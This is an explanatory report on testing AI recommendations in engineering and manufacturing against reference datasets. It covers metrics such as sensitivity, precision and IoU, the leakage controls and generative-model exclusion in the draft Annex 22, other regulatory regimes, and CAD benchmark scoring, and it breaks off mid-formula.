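# Checking AI recommendations in engineering and manufacturing against reference datasets

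## What does it mean to check an AI recommendation against a reference dataset?

A reference dataset, also called a golden dataset, is a fixed, version-controlled set of cases with trusted answers. Engineers run an AI tool on every case, compare its recommendations with the trusted answers, and rely on the tool only if the result reaches a minimum they set beforehand. The tool's training data must not include any of the cases.

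*Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026) describes one such check. The machine being tested photographs plastic strips of five liquid-filled vials at the end of a pharmaceutical line and rejects strips with scratches, burns, deformations or stray particles. The client supplied a test kit of 141 defective and 120 sound strips. The machine inspected each strip ten times, and a strip counted as correctly classified only if at least seven of the verdicts were right. To pass, the machine had to do at least as well as human inspectors had done on the same kit. It correctly classified 96.8% of the defective strips and 96.0% of the sound ones. The paper does not give the inspectors' score, so readers cannot tell what score the machine needed to pass.

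Recommendations to accept or reject a part are the easiest to check because there are only two possible answers. Other recommendations, such as proposed geometry, are harder to check. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* announced models that help engineers design, simulate and build physical products. *AIMold* (2026) presents a system that designs injection moulds and a dataset that pairs each plastic part with a professionally designed mould. In that dataset, the answer for each part is a whole assembly, with upper and lower halves, the surface where they meet, and as many extra components as it takes to get the part out.

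Material choices are harder to check against a single answer. *MSEval* (2024) takes its reference answers from a survey of professionals in materials and design, so the reference is a range of opinions. Tolerances, the permitted deviations from a stated dimension, also matter, because a shape that is easy to make loosely may be impossible to make precisely. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks-Based Tolerance-Aware Manufacturability Assessment Integrating Design-for-Manufacturing Principles* (2026) describes a model that uses a part's dimensions and tolerances to estimate the probability that a workshop can make it. The model gave a probability of 0.004 to a design with sharp internal corners, a thin wall and an overly deep hole. Rounding the pocket corners so that a 5 mm cutter would fit raised the probability only to 0.022, because the other problems remained.

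A model of this sort checks manufacturability (DFM), meaning whether a given process can make a design at acceptable cost and quality. *BenDFM* (2026) supplies 20,000 computer-generated sheet-metal parts with labels for testing such checks on bending. Some of the labels depend on the manufacturing set-up, and these were hard for the two tested models to predict.

AI systems also recommend process settings. *MillBill* (2026) describes an AI agent that chooses the machining operations for a part, their order, the cutters and the cutting parameters. In *When AI Bends Metal* (2025), an automated workflow chose the friction, pressure and sheet thickness for forming a car roof. It found better settings than two people working by hand, an expert who stopped after seven attempts and an unskilled user who stopped after four, each assuming that no improvement was left. Anyone who had used the expert's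 choice as the reference answer would have marked the better settings wrong.

### The parts of a check

A check begins with the intended use, a written description of the task, inputs and conditions for which people will rely on the tool. If the description is vague, it can be unclear which dataset to check against. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026), a study of fuel injector needles, distinguishes finding a surface irregularity from judging the part unacceptable, since some marks are harmless under the acceptance criteria. The same model would get different scores on a dataset of needles with visible marks and a dataset of needles to scrap.

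The next step is to choose the cases. *Golden Dataset*, a glossary entry from the vision software company Ultralytics, advises choosing them deliberately instead of sampling at random, so that they include common cases, known hard ones, rare events, and every camera, site and lighting condition that matters. Each of these categories is a subgroup, a part of the intended use that engineers test separately.

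Every case needs a reference answer, the answer that the testers accept as correct. Ultralytics recommends that at least two trained people label each example and that an expert settle their disagreements. Sometimes arithmetic is enough to establish the answer, although few manufacturing faults are that easy to prove. Chen and Cheng (2026), in *AI-assisted auditing review of mechanical engineering drawings*, checked a drawing of a connecting rod in which a pin fits into a bore. The bore may measure 55.070 to 55.090 and the pin 54.992 to 55.000. The smallest gap is 55.070 − 55.000 = 0.070 and the largest is 55.090 − 54.992 = 0.098, which match the limits printed on the drawing. When they changed the printed maximum to 0.099, the same subtraction revealed the mismatch.

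The scoring rule determines how an output earns credit. Ferrari and colleagues' seven-out-of-ten requirement is a scoring rule, and so is their policy of rejecting a whole strip if any one region of any vial looks wrong. That policy lets fewer bad strips through but discards more good ones. An output doesn't always have to match the reference exactly. The MillBill agent's proposed order of operations passes if, after minor repairs, it has no more critical violations than the reference order, so two quite different orders can both pass.

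The acceptance threshold is the minimum result the tool must reach, and the testers set it before the test. It can be a plain number or a comparison with human inspectors or the model already in use. The right threshold depends largely on the consequences of each kind of error. A single overall figure may not be enough. Ultralytics gives the example of a factory that blocks a new model because it finds fewer small cracks, even though its overall score is higher.

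The last step is to decide whether to put the tool into use for the purpose described at the start or return it to its developers. In some industries a regulator or a standard prescribes how to carry out and document the process, but the parts stay much the same.

### Master parts and golden samples

Factories had physical references long before they had datasets. A master part is a part that has been carefully measured and kept as a reference. If a measuring machine later returns different numbers for it, the machine is probably at fault. In *accuracy checks*, a 2023 thread on a user forum of the equipment maker Zeiss, one contributor measures several master parts every week and expects the results to match the original measurements to within 10% of the tolerance, or 0.01 mm for a dimension with a tolerance of 0.1 mm. This routine has the same elements as a check against a dataset: cases,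 reference answers and an acceptance threshold. In *validating between calibrations tracking machine drift*, a 2025 thread on the same forum, another user approves of "golden parts" as long as they stay in a climate-controlled room, in a box or fixture that will not distort them. These precautions protect the reference from unwanted changes, as version control does for a dataset.

A golden sample serves a slightly different purpose. An engineer thoroughly inspects a prototype or an early unit off the line and declares it the standard for later units, which saves writing down every dimension, colour and hardness. *The risks of the "Golden" sample* (2019) puts the "bad baseline" first among the dangers. Sooner or later the sample turns out to be wrong, and then a part can match it and still be bad. Reference answers in a dataset carry the same risk.

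Electronics makers inspect circuit boards by comparing them with a golden board, one known to be good. I-Connect007, a trade publication, likens this to working with a bitmap, because the system compares each component as one whole image instead of measuring its features. A single good board cannot show whether the inspection program would catch a bad one. EMSNow's *From Ping-Pong to Perfection* describes software that runs an inspection program against the factory's whole history of real defects and possible false alarms, which is very close to a reference dataset. In its example, the program would have missed one true defect and raised five false alarms, and the programmer could correct it before production.

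A physical reference can be used to correct a machine as well as check it, but a dataset used to check a model should not also be used to correct it. In Modern Machine Shop's *Automatic Part Verification Through Reference Comparison*, a machining centre probes an object of known size and uses the difference between the known and measured values to correct both its measurements and its next cuts. This is harmless because a probe cannot memorise the object. But a model corrected with the answers to a test can memorise them, so it will score well on that test whether or not it has improved at anything else.

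### Training, validation and test data

Developers therefore divide their data into three sets. They use training data to set the model's internal parameters, validation data to choose between versions of the model and tune its settings, and test data only once those choices are final. Validation data are kept separate because each choice based on them fits the model slightly to those particular cases. A developer who tries forty versions and keeps the one with the best validation score has selected partly for skill and partly for luck on those cases, so the score overstates how well that version performs.

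A reference dataset is a kind of test data. Ultralytics calls it a test set "promoted to a long-lived, governed reference", which a team may reuse for many versions of a model. Reuse reintroduces some risk of leakage, because developers who keep looking at the score will start to use it to guide their changes. Leakage is any way that information about the test cases reaches the model or its developers before the test. A benchmark is a public reference dataset with a shared scoring rule, meant for comparing many tools. For example, *MechVQA* (2026) is a benchmark built from real part and assembly drawings, with ten kinds of task that range from recognising what is on the sheet to judging it against drafting standards. A company's own reference dataset is usually private and fitted to its own products.

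The word "validation" causes confusion because papers on factory AI use it in two senses. In machine learning, validation data are used to tune a model, whereas in engineering, validating something means proving that it is fit for its intended use. A high score on tuning data is weak evidence of that fitness. Ferrari and colleagues set aside 10% of their 2.8 million training images for "validation", and later use "industrial validation" for the comparison with human inspectors. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) uses both senses in one sentence about a module that detects and tracks cooker hoods on a conveyor. The module was "validated" against trusted inspections and came close to 100% accuracy "on the validation set". The paper attributes this result to the quality of the curated dataset and the steady lighting and camera position. A buyer who reads a claim like this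 should ask whether anyone adjusted the tool after seeing how it did on those cases.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a company wants to use an AI reviewer that reads part drawings and flags those with a manufacturing fault. It tests the reviewer on 500 drawings, of which 50 have a confirmed fault and 450 are sound. The reviewer flags 46 of the 50 faulty drawings and wrongly flags 27 of the sound ones.

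| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty drawings | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| Sound drawings | 27 | 423 | 450 |
| Total | 73 | 427 | 500 |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers usually call recall, is the share of faulty cases that the tool flags, 46 / 50 = 92%. Specificity is the share of sound cases that the tool lets through, 423 / 450 = 94%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are faulty, 46 / 73 = 63%, so an engineer who opens a flagged drawing will find nothing wrong with it more than a third of the time. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the tool gets right, (46 + 423) / 500 = 93.8%.

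Accuracy is the least useful figure here, although people tend to quote it first. A tool that never flags anything gets all 450 sound drawings right and scores 450 / 500 = 90%, less than four points below the AI reviewer, yet its sensitivity is zero because it finds no faults. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, shows the difference clearly, with 93% for the reviewer and 50% for the tool that never flags anything. The problem shrinks when faulty and sound cases are about equally common. In the vial kit, 54% of the strips were defective, and Ferrari and colleagues give that rough balance as their reason for reporting accuracy.

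Precision also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose only one drawing in a hundred has a fault in daily work, and the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Out of 10,000 drawings, it would flag 92 of the 100 faulty ones and 594 of the 9,900 sound ones. Its precision would fall to 92 / 686, or about 13%.

Proposals for testing real drawing reviewers use the same measures. Chen and Cheng have planned but not run a test that would measure recall on critical violations, precision, and the number of false findings per drawing. Leo AI, a vendor in this market, suggests in its guide *Best AI for Engineering Drawings in 2026* a blind trial on 30 to 50 of the buyer's own released drawings, including 10 to 15 with documented faults that earlier checks had missed. The trial would score recall first, because it justifies the purchase, and precision second, because staff will keep reading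 the reports only if precision is high enough. This is sensible, but between a fifth and a half of the drawings in such a trial are faulty, so precision will look much better than in ordinary use, where faults are rarer.

All these figures depend on the operating threshold, the score above which the tool flags a case. If the company lowers the threshold, the tool will catch more faults but also raise more false alarms. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen faulty case higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so random scoring gives about 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%.

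The invented test has 50 × 450 = 22,500 pairs of one faulty and one sound drawing. In 46 × 423 = 19,458 pairs, the tool flagged the faulty drawing and passed the sound one, so it must have ranked them correctly. In 4 × 27 = 108 pairs, it did the reverse, so it must have ranked them incorrectly. The flags alone don't determine how it ranked the other pairs. The tool's AUROC is therefore between 86.5% and 99.5%, and the company would need each drawing's score to calculate the exact value.

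## What procedure do regulators and standards set out?

The most explicit written procedure is in *Annex 22* from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), which brings together medicines inspectorates from many countries. This six-page draft on AI in the manufacture of medicines would become part of the European Union's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). Inspectors working with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted it in cooperation with PIC/S, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. The public could comment on it from July to October 2025. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that factories outside the EU that export medicines to it would also have to comply.

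Ib Alstrup, a Danish medicines inspector, had covered many of the same points in *Questions to critical GxP AI/ML applications* (2021), a list of sixteen questions for companies. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists him as rapporteur, or lead, of the group drafting the annex.

### The steps in the draft

The company first describes the intended use in detail. The description must cover the input data, all their common and rare variations, and any limitations or likely errors. An expert in the manufacturing process takes responsibility for the description, and the company approves it before acceptance testing starts. Where it makes sense, the company also divides the inputs into subgroups, for example by site, equipment, material, or type and severity of defect.

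A case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* shows why site belongs on that list. A drug company used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of incidents in its factories. The tool had been trained on data from a site that makes sterile products and looked for words such as "sterile". Reports from a packaging site didn't contain those words, so the tool rated every incident there as medium or low, including some that were high risk. Testing packaging as a separate subgroup would probably have exposed the problem before anyone relied on the ratings.

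The next step is to set the metrics and the acceptance thresholds, which the draft calls acceptance criteria. For accept-or-reject decisions, it suggests the table of right and wrong verdicts, sensitivity, specificity, accuracy, precision and the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. The hypothetical drawing reviewer's F1 score is 2 × 46 / (2 × 46 + 27 + 4) = 92 / 123, or 75%. Its accuracy is much higher, at 93.8%, because accuracy counts the 423 sound drawings it correctly passed and F1 does not. The thresholds can differ between subgroups, so a factory could require higher sensitivity for cracks than for scratches. The process expert is again responsible for this step, and the company must approve the thresholds before the test.

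The draft requires, under the heading "No decrease", that a model's acceptance criteria be "at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces". Ferrari and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they tested their vial-inspection machine and human inspectors on the same kit. The rule sets only a minimum, and the old process may have been poor. It also requires the company to know how well the old process performs, but Drapeau writes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human work they want to automate. In its response to the consultation, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025), a professional association, noted that AI may change a process so much that no direct comparison is possible, and asked for wording that allows for this.

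The company then selects the test data. They should represent the whole intended use, include every subgroup, and be numerous enough to calculate the metrics with adequate statistical confidence, both overall and in each subgroup. The draft gives no minimum number. ISPE worried that inspectors could read "full sample space" as a demand to test every possible input, and proposed asking for common, rare and edge cases instead. Alstrup's earlier list includes checking whether the test set contains enough difficult cases, such as telling a Siberian husky from a wolf.

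Labels need "a very high degree of correctness". The company can have several experts check them independently, or use validated equipment or laboratory tests. It must specify in advance how it will process the data, for example by rescaling images, and explain why the result still represents real use. It must also justify every exclusion, which makes it harder to drop blurred photographs that a model handles badly. The drafters advise against generated test data and labels, and any use of them needs full justification. Under a rule like this, a company that wanted to test on computer-generated parts such as BenDFM's would have to explain why they were good enough.

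The draft's most detailed rules are about isolating test data to prevent leakage. The company can collect the test data only after training and validation are complete, or it can split them off from a larger pool before training begins. If it splits a pool, the developers must never have had access to the test portion. The company has to restrict access to the test data, log every access and change, and keep no copies elsewhere. It also records which data it used for testing, when, and how many times, so an inspector can see whether a team has run the same test repeatedly.

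A physical part, such as a vial, that appears in the final test should not have appeared in training or validation, unless the features of interest are independent. Otherwise the model might score well because it had already learned the same scratch from another photograph. People who have had access to the test data should not help to train or validate the same model. If a company is too small to separate these roles, such a person may work on the model only when paired with a colleague who has not had access.

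ISPE accepted the principle of independent test data but asked the drafters to delete most of this detail because companies might find it very difficult to apply. Deleting it would give companies more freedom but leave inspectors with little to look for. An access log is one of the few ways to check a developer's claim that nobody looked at the test data.

Before running the test, the company writes and approves a plan. The plan summarises the intended use and sets out the metrics, thresholds, test data, test steps and how to calculate the results. If the testers depart from the plan, leave out some of the data or find that the model misses a threshold, they must document, investigate and "fully" justify it. Read literally, this allows a company to justify a missed threshold instead of rejecting the model, which makes fixing the threshold in advance less useful. The company keeps the records,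 the test data and, where relevant, the physical test objects.

A good score is not enough for approval, because the model may have reached the right verdicts for the wrong reasons. If the defective vials in a dataset all came from one camera, for instance, a model could learn to recognise that camera's reflections. During testing, the system should record which features contributed to each decision. For a photograph, the record can be a heat map that colours the areas that most influenced the verdict. For other data, the draft mentions SHAP and LIME, two methods for estimating how much each input contributed. Someone reviews these features before the company approves the results.

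The system should also log the model's confidence in each verdict, where applicable. If the confidence is very low, the company should consider having the model answer "undecided". Alstrup asks whether being 50.01% sure that a picture shows a dog is enough for a model to call it a dog. The draft has no rule for scoring undecided cases, and how testers score them can change the result considerably. If the hypothetical drawing reviewer had answered "undecided" on the four faulty drawings it missed, its sensitivity would be 46 / 46 = 100% if the testers left those drawings out, but still 46 / 50 = 92% if they counted them as misses.

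Once the model is in use, the company has to assess every change to the model, the surrounding system, the process or the objects it inspects, and decide whether to repeat the test. It must justify any decision not to. It also monitors for unauthorised changes, for falling performance (as when a lamp ages), and for inputs drifting outside the intended use. The company with the incident-rating tool has since adopted a stricter rule of this kind, which requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it has not been trained on.

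The draft allows less testing when a person makes the final decision with the model's help. The company must then monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any manual process, and may have to check every output.

### The exclusion of generative models

All of this applies to critical uses, those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these, the draft allows only models that are static (they do not keep learning during use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". They may be used for other work if qualified people are responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable.

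An inspection model that is deterministic in this sense can still pass a vial once and reject it the next time, because each inspection produces a slightly different photograph. Developers can make a language model much more repeatable by having it always choose the most probable next word, but the draft would still exclude it. The glossary doesn't define generative AI, which could cause trouble because engineers also call some inspection models generative. For example, Ferrari and colleagues call their vial-inspection algorithm "deep generative".

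The drafters gave no reasons for the exclusion. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the page for an expert workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, gives a good idea of their concerns. The agency asked the experts whether safeguards could reliably catch hallucinations, incorrect recommendations and fabricated data, and whether the safeguards would still work after the underlying model changed. It also asked whether any critical decisions are beyond what safeguards and human oversight, in any combination, could adequately control.

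Drapeau identifies four of the draft's controls that generative models have trouble meeting. A company cannot show that its test cases were absent from a vast training set it has never seen. When a language model explains an answer, the explanation is more output and may not reflect how the model reached the answer. The probability the model assigns to its words does not measure whether they are true, so it is a poor basis for an "undecided" verdict. And a vendor can change a model it hosts, perhaps without the customer noticing, so that the old test result no longer describes the model in use.

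Companies can work around some of these problems. The draft lets them collect test data after training has finished, and a photograph taken this month cannot be in the training data of a model completed last year. New incident reports are less safe, because they may closely resemble old ones. A company can also run a model on its own computers and freeze it, if the developer has released the model's parameters. The problems with explanations and confidence are harder to solve, especially when the output is a paragraph of text instead of a verdict.

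EMA (2026) reported in February that the consultation drew about 1,300 comments. ISPE's main objection was that the draft sorts models by technology when it should sort uses by risk. International guidance on quality risk management treats risk as a matter of degree, but the draft divides uses into critical and non-critical. The draft also never defines a "direct" impact. ISPE wanted the annex to allow generative and continuously learning models in critical uses if a company could justify them and keep them under control.

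ISPE also suggested other measures of reliability, including the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a model assigns and the actual outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If a model assigns a 90% probability to a part being faulty, and it is, that case adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to the total before averaging. If the part is sound, the case adds 0.9² = 0.81. The score therefore penalises confident mistakes heavily, but it only works when the outcome is clearly true or false, which may not be the case for a long written answer.

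The most persuasive version of the objection compares models with human inspectors, who don't always give the same verdict on the same vial either, as Klimas points out in *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output*, a post on ISPE's blog. Manufacturers therefore test their inspectors. In the Knapp method, inspectors examine the same set of containers repeatedly, which gives an estimate of how likely they are to reject each one. An automated system is acceptable if it does at least as well as the inspectors. Klimas proposes a similar "AI Golden Set", with repeat tests at intervals and whenever something important changes.

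This is a good argument against excluding a model merely because its answers vary, since repeated tests can measure the variation. But a model may still be less safe than an inspector with the same score. Klimas concedes that AI can fail more abruptly and more systemically than people. A fault in a model affects every line that uses it, while a tired inspector affects only one shift. Klimas would also accept limits on some uses, such as irreversible decisions to release a batch and fully autonomous controls with no independent check.

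*Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), from the drug industry's international federation, IFPMA, calls the draft very prescriptive and restrictive, and notes that EU annexes are regulation, not just guidance. Other countries may also adopt the text through PIC/S, which would extend its restrictions beyond Europe.

The drafters may stop judging models by whether they are deterministic. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' working group, told O'Connell (2026) in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* that the drafters would decide whether to look instead at a model's impact on product quality and patient safety, and at how to reduce the risks. In February EMA expected to publish the final document by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, put publication in early 2027. The annex was still a consultation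 draft on 4 November 2026, and the drafters had not published a revised text.

### What other regimes require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a more flexible approach. According to Drapeau, its January 2025 draft guidance sets out seven steps for assessing whether a model is credible for a particular "context of use". The amount of evidence a company needs depends on the risk. IFPMA connects this idea with the engineering standard ASME V&V 40. Existing duties still apply. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter about AI-generated specifications and production records that had gone into use without adequate review by the quality unit.

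In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its method learning assurance. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning starts from the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the model must work. This domain plays much the same role as the intended use. The applicant derives data requirements from it, including accuracy, completeness and representativeness, and keeps the training, validation and test sets separate. The required performance comes from the safety assessment of the whole system, so there is no single pass mark.

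EASA goes further than Annex 22 in two respects. Applicants must quantify generalisation, meaning how much worse the model might perform on new data than on its training data. They must also verify the model twice, once after training and again after converting it to run on its final hardware. Conversion often means storing the model's parameters with fewer digits, which can change some of its answers. Annex 22 has no separate step for verifying the converted model and would treat the conversion like any other change.

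The EU AI Act covers all industries, but its detailed requirements for test data apply only to high-risk systems. According to Mondaq's *Stakeholder input will influence guidelines for AI Act implementation in healthcare*, a system can qualify as high-risk by being a safety component of a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or by operating in one of the sensitive areas in Annex III. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the particular setting where people will use the system.

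Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the provider must state that level and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they have defined beforehand. None of these articles sets a figure or requires the system to match the process it replaces, but a buyer can compare the declared accuracy with the system's result on the buyer's own reference dataset. Legislators originally planned to apply these requirements to Annex III systems from August 2026 and to Annex I products from August 2027, but IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026) gives the current dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

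The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, concerns the safety of people near machines. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, such as a system that stops a press when it detects a hand. For machines whose safe operation depends on sensor data, the manufacturer's technical file must describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations and the data, testing and validation used for it. The regulation sets no accuracy level for these tests. A camera that only sorts good parts from bad ones usually has no safety function, so these provisions would not apply to it.

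The ISO/IEC 5259 series is a set of voluntary standards for the quality of data used in analytics and machine learning in any industry. It defines measures for properties such as completeness, balance and representativeness, and describes how an organisation should manage data quality, including labelling. A company could use it to specify, for example, what share of its test cases must have a complete label. But the company has to choose the target itself, and a dataset can meet every target and still be too easy a test.

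### Design assistants outside the rules

Most AI design assistants fall outside all the binding rules. They include tools that propose the geometry of ordinary parts, design moulds, review drawings, check manufacturability or recommend machining settings. Annex 22 applies only to medicines, and EASA's method is for machine learning in aviation. The Machinery Regulation covers the machine and its safety functions, not the software an engineer used to design it. A drawing reviewer is not normally a safety component, and mechanical design is not one of the areas in Annex III of the AI Act. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, similarly believes the Act's high-risk rules would not cover most uses of AI in medicines research and development, a reading in which EFPIA has an obvious interest.

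Whether these rules apply depends more on how a tool is used than on what type of tool it is. A model that recommends settings for moulding plastic toys is outside them, but the same model could come under Annex 22 if its settings directly affected the quality of a medicine. The finished product still has to meet the laws that apply to it. An aircraft bracket needs the same evidence of strength whether an engineer or an AI system proposed its shape, although nobody has to show how often the system proposes bad shapes.

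A company that buys a design assistant therefore has to write its own test procedure or adapt an existing one. Most of Annex 22 would need little change for a drawing reviewer or a manufacturability checker. Its exclusion of generative models would be the hardest part to apply, because many design assistants are generative. The company would have to run each test case several times, as Ferrari and colleagues did with their vials, and decide beforehand how many answers must be right.

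## How is a recommended design or setting scored against the reference?

A company has to decide what counts as a right answer before it can measure how often a design assistant is right. This is easy for a drawing reviewer, which either flags a known fault or doesn't. But a bracket can have many good shapes, and a milling job can run well at many combinations of speed and feed. A rule that rewards closeness to one reference answer would penalise good alternatives, such as the car-roof settings that beat the expert's. Scoring methods differ in how much freedom they leave the designer, and each misses different kinds of mistake.

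### Exact match and tolerances

Under the strictest rule, exact match, an answer is right only if it is identical to the reference. This suits questions with a limited list of possible answers. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026), a benchmark for computer-aided design (CAD), uses exact match to test whether AI models can work out how two parts fit together. The model receives two parts with every face and edge numbered. It has to name the type of joint and the face or edge on each part where they meet, and its answer must match a joint recorded in the original CAD data. Eight models each attempted 120 pairs. They put a correct pair of faces or edges first in 542 of the 960 attempts, but also got the joint type and the order of the parts right in only 143 of those.

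Some of the rejected answers were probably good. Two parts fixed rigidly together often have several flat faces that could meet, so a model can correctly predict that the parts don't move and still be marked wrong for choosing a different pair of faces from the recorded one. Singh and colleagues reduce this problem by accepting geometrically equivalent faces, but they acknowledge that their records don't include every joint that would work.

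Recommended numbers rarely match the reference exactly, so testers allow a tolerance. In the same benchmark, a joint's position may be off by up to 1% of the part's size and its direction by up to 5°. Of 142 joints that the models identified correctly, 110 fell within the limits. But 1% of a part 200 mm across is 2 mm, enough for many pins to miss their holes. The scoring tolerance may therefore be much looser than the tolerance the product needs.

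Tolerances on process settings cause a different problem, because the settings act together. Suppose the reference answer for a milling job is a spindle speed of 8,000 revolutions per minute and a feed of 1,600 mm per minute, with a two-toothed cutter. Each tooth removes a chip 1,600 / (8,000 × 2) = 0.100 mm thick. If the testers allow 10% either way on each setting, a recommendation of 7,200 and 1,760 passes. Its chips are 1,760 / (7,200 × 2) = 0.122 mm thick, 22% more than the reference, which might break a small cutter. A recommendation of 6,000 and 1,200 fails on both settings, although its chips are 0.100 mm thick and the only difference is that the job takes longer. Scoring the chip thickness would be better than scoring each setting separately, and scoring the finished part would be better still.

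### Geometric overlap

For shapes, a common measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume two shapes share divided by the total volume they cover together. Identical shapes score 1, and shapes that don't overlap score 0.

Suppose a reference block measures 40 × 20 × 10 mm, with a volume of 8,000 mm³. An AI tool proposes the same block with the same centre, but turned by 90° so that its long side runs across the reference. The two blocks share 20 × 20 × 10 = 4,000 mm³ and together cover 8,000 + 8,000 − 4,000 = 12,000 mm³. The IoU is therefore 4,000 / 12,000 = 0.33, which is low even though the proposed block has the correct shape and size. *ExpConCAD* (2026) corrects for this by comparing the proposal with the reference in 24 orientations and keeping the best score, which here would be 1.

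IoU also gives little weight to small features, however important they are, and this is harder to deal with than rotation. Suppose the reference is a mounting plate of 100 × 60 × 10 mm with four 6 mm holes, and the written request didn't fix the length. The holes remove about 1,131 mm³, so the reference has a volume of 58,869 mm³. A plate with no holes is useless, but it has a volume of 60,000 mm³ and scores 58,869 / 60,000 = 0.98. A plate with all four holes in the right places, but 5 mm longer at one end, is a good result, yet it scores lower, at 58,869 / 61,869 = 0.95.

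Chamfer distance, another common measure, has a similar weakness. The software scatters points over both surfaces, finds the distance from each point to the nearest point on the other surface, and averages the results. A small missing hole affects few of the points. *RealCADBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of factory components with expert-checked references, adds a surface IoU that gives more weight to boundaries and thin details. Models score much lower on it, with the best of the nine tested averaging 0.17, compared with 0.45 on ordinary IoU. The benchmark's software removes differences in overall scale before it compares the shapes, so a part with the right proportions but half the right size would lose nothing on either IoU measure.

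Most current tools write a program that builds the part, and if the program crashes, there is no shape to score for overlap. *Text2CAD-Bench* (2026) therefore warns readers to consider overlap together with the share of programs that fail. In RealCADBench, the model Kimi K3 had the highest average overlap (IoU), 0.45, but only 34% of its programs produced a valid part. GPT-5.5 had an IoU of 0.38, and 93% of its programs produced a valid part. If each failure counted as zero, Kimi K3's score would fall to roughly 0.15 and GPT-5.5's to roughly 0.36, putting GPT-5.5 ahead.

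### Executable checks on the design

Testers can check a design directly against its requirements instead of measuring its distance from a reference. Mallis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests*, argue that a written request almost never determines a unique shape, so similarity to one shape is the wrong test of whether a design satisfies the request. They use short programs that measure the design and return pass or fail. For the mounting plate, one program could count the holes and another could measure their diameter, so the plate without holes would fail and the longer plate would pass.

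Mallis and colleagues use a language model to automate writing and testing the checks. The model first alters a correct reference design to make faulty versions, called mutants, that each break a requirement. For a short, wide cylinder with one large central hole, a mutant might have several small holes instead. The model then writes checks from the text of the request, without access to the reference design. Software runs the checks on the reference, on copies of it that have been moved, rotated or rescaled, and on the mutants. The model revises the checks until the reference passes them all and every mutant fails at least one, or until it runs out of rounds. Any check the reference still fails is discarded.

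The resulting benchmark covers 200 designs, each requested in a brief and a detailed version. It has 5,937 checks, or about 15 per request, and a design must pass every check for its request. This is demanding because a tool that passed each check 95% of the time, independently, would pass all 15 only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46).

The method's main weakness is missing checks. A design can pass every check and still be useless if, for example, no check requires that a spanner can reach the bolts. Mutants reveal missing checks only for faults that someone thought of, and here the same language model generates both the faults and the checks, so it may omit the same problem from both. Reference designs are still useful because they expose incorrect checks.

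### Comparing simulated behaviour

CADEngBench tests single parts at several levels, from whether the program runs to whether the part behaves like the reference under load, because a part can have the right holes and dimensions and still bend too far. It has 300 parts, 159 from BenchCAD and 141 from Autodesk's Fusion 360 Gallery. Each AI model must build every part from a written brief, usually with pictures, and in a separate task edit an existing CAD model of the part.

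| Level | What the part must do | Pass rates of the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The program runs and produces a valid solid that survives export to a standard CAD file and re-import | 13.3% to 58.0% |
| L1 | The solid meets every requirement that the software can measure, including simple manufacturability limits | 5.0% to 30.0% |
| L2, generation | Changing a named dimension changes the right feature and leaves protected features alone | 6.3% to 41.4% |
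| L2, editing | A requested change to an existing part works and has no side effects | 59.3% to 72.3% |
| L3 | Stress and deformation stay within limits and match the reference | 27.0% to 46.3% of comparable cases |

The manufacturability limits at L1 require walls at least 1 mm thick, and holes at least 2 mm wide and no deeper than eight times their diameter. Singh and colleagues describe these as general screens and don't claim that a part that passes can be made. The eight models wrote 2,400 programs, of which 1,030 produced valid solids. Only 432 programs met all the stated requirements, which is 42% of those that produced valid solids and 18% of the total.

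At the next level, the evaluator rebuilds the part with different values of one named dimension. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash produced a part that was correct at its original size and had a named dimension for its chamfer, the bevelled edge. The evaluator tried six values and got the same solid each time, because the dimension wasn't connected to anything. An engineer would have discovered this only when trying to change the part. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the dimension test on 120 parts but met the requirements on only 85, so some of its parts must have passed the dimension test without meeting the requirements, even though the paper presents each level as depending on the one before.

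L3 uses finite element analysis, which divides a solid into many small pieces and calculates how they deform under load. It covers 164 parts: 89 pulled along their length, 31 fixed at one end and pushed sideways at the other, and 44 held in place while accelerating. The evaluator gives the generated part and the reference part the same material, supports and loads, and compares stress, maximum displacement and one further measure that depends on the type of load. For each quantity q, the difference is

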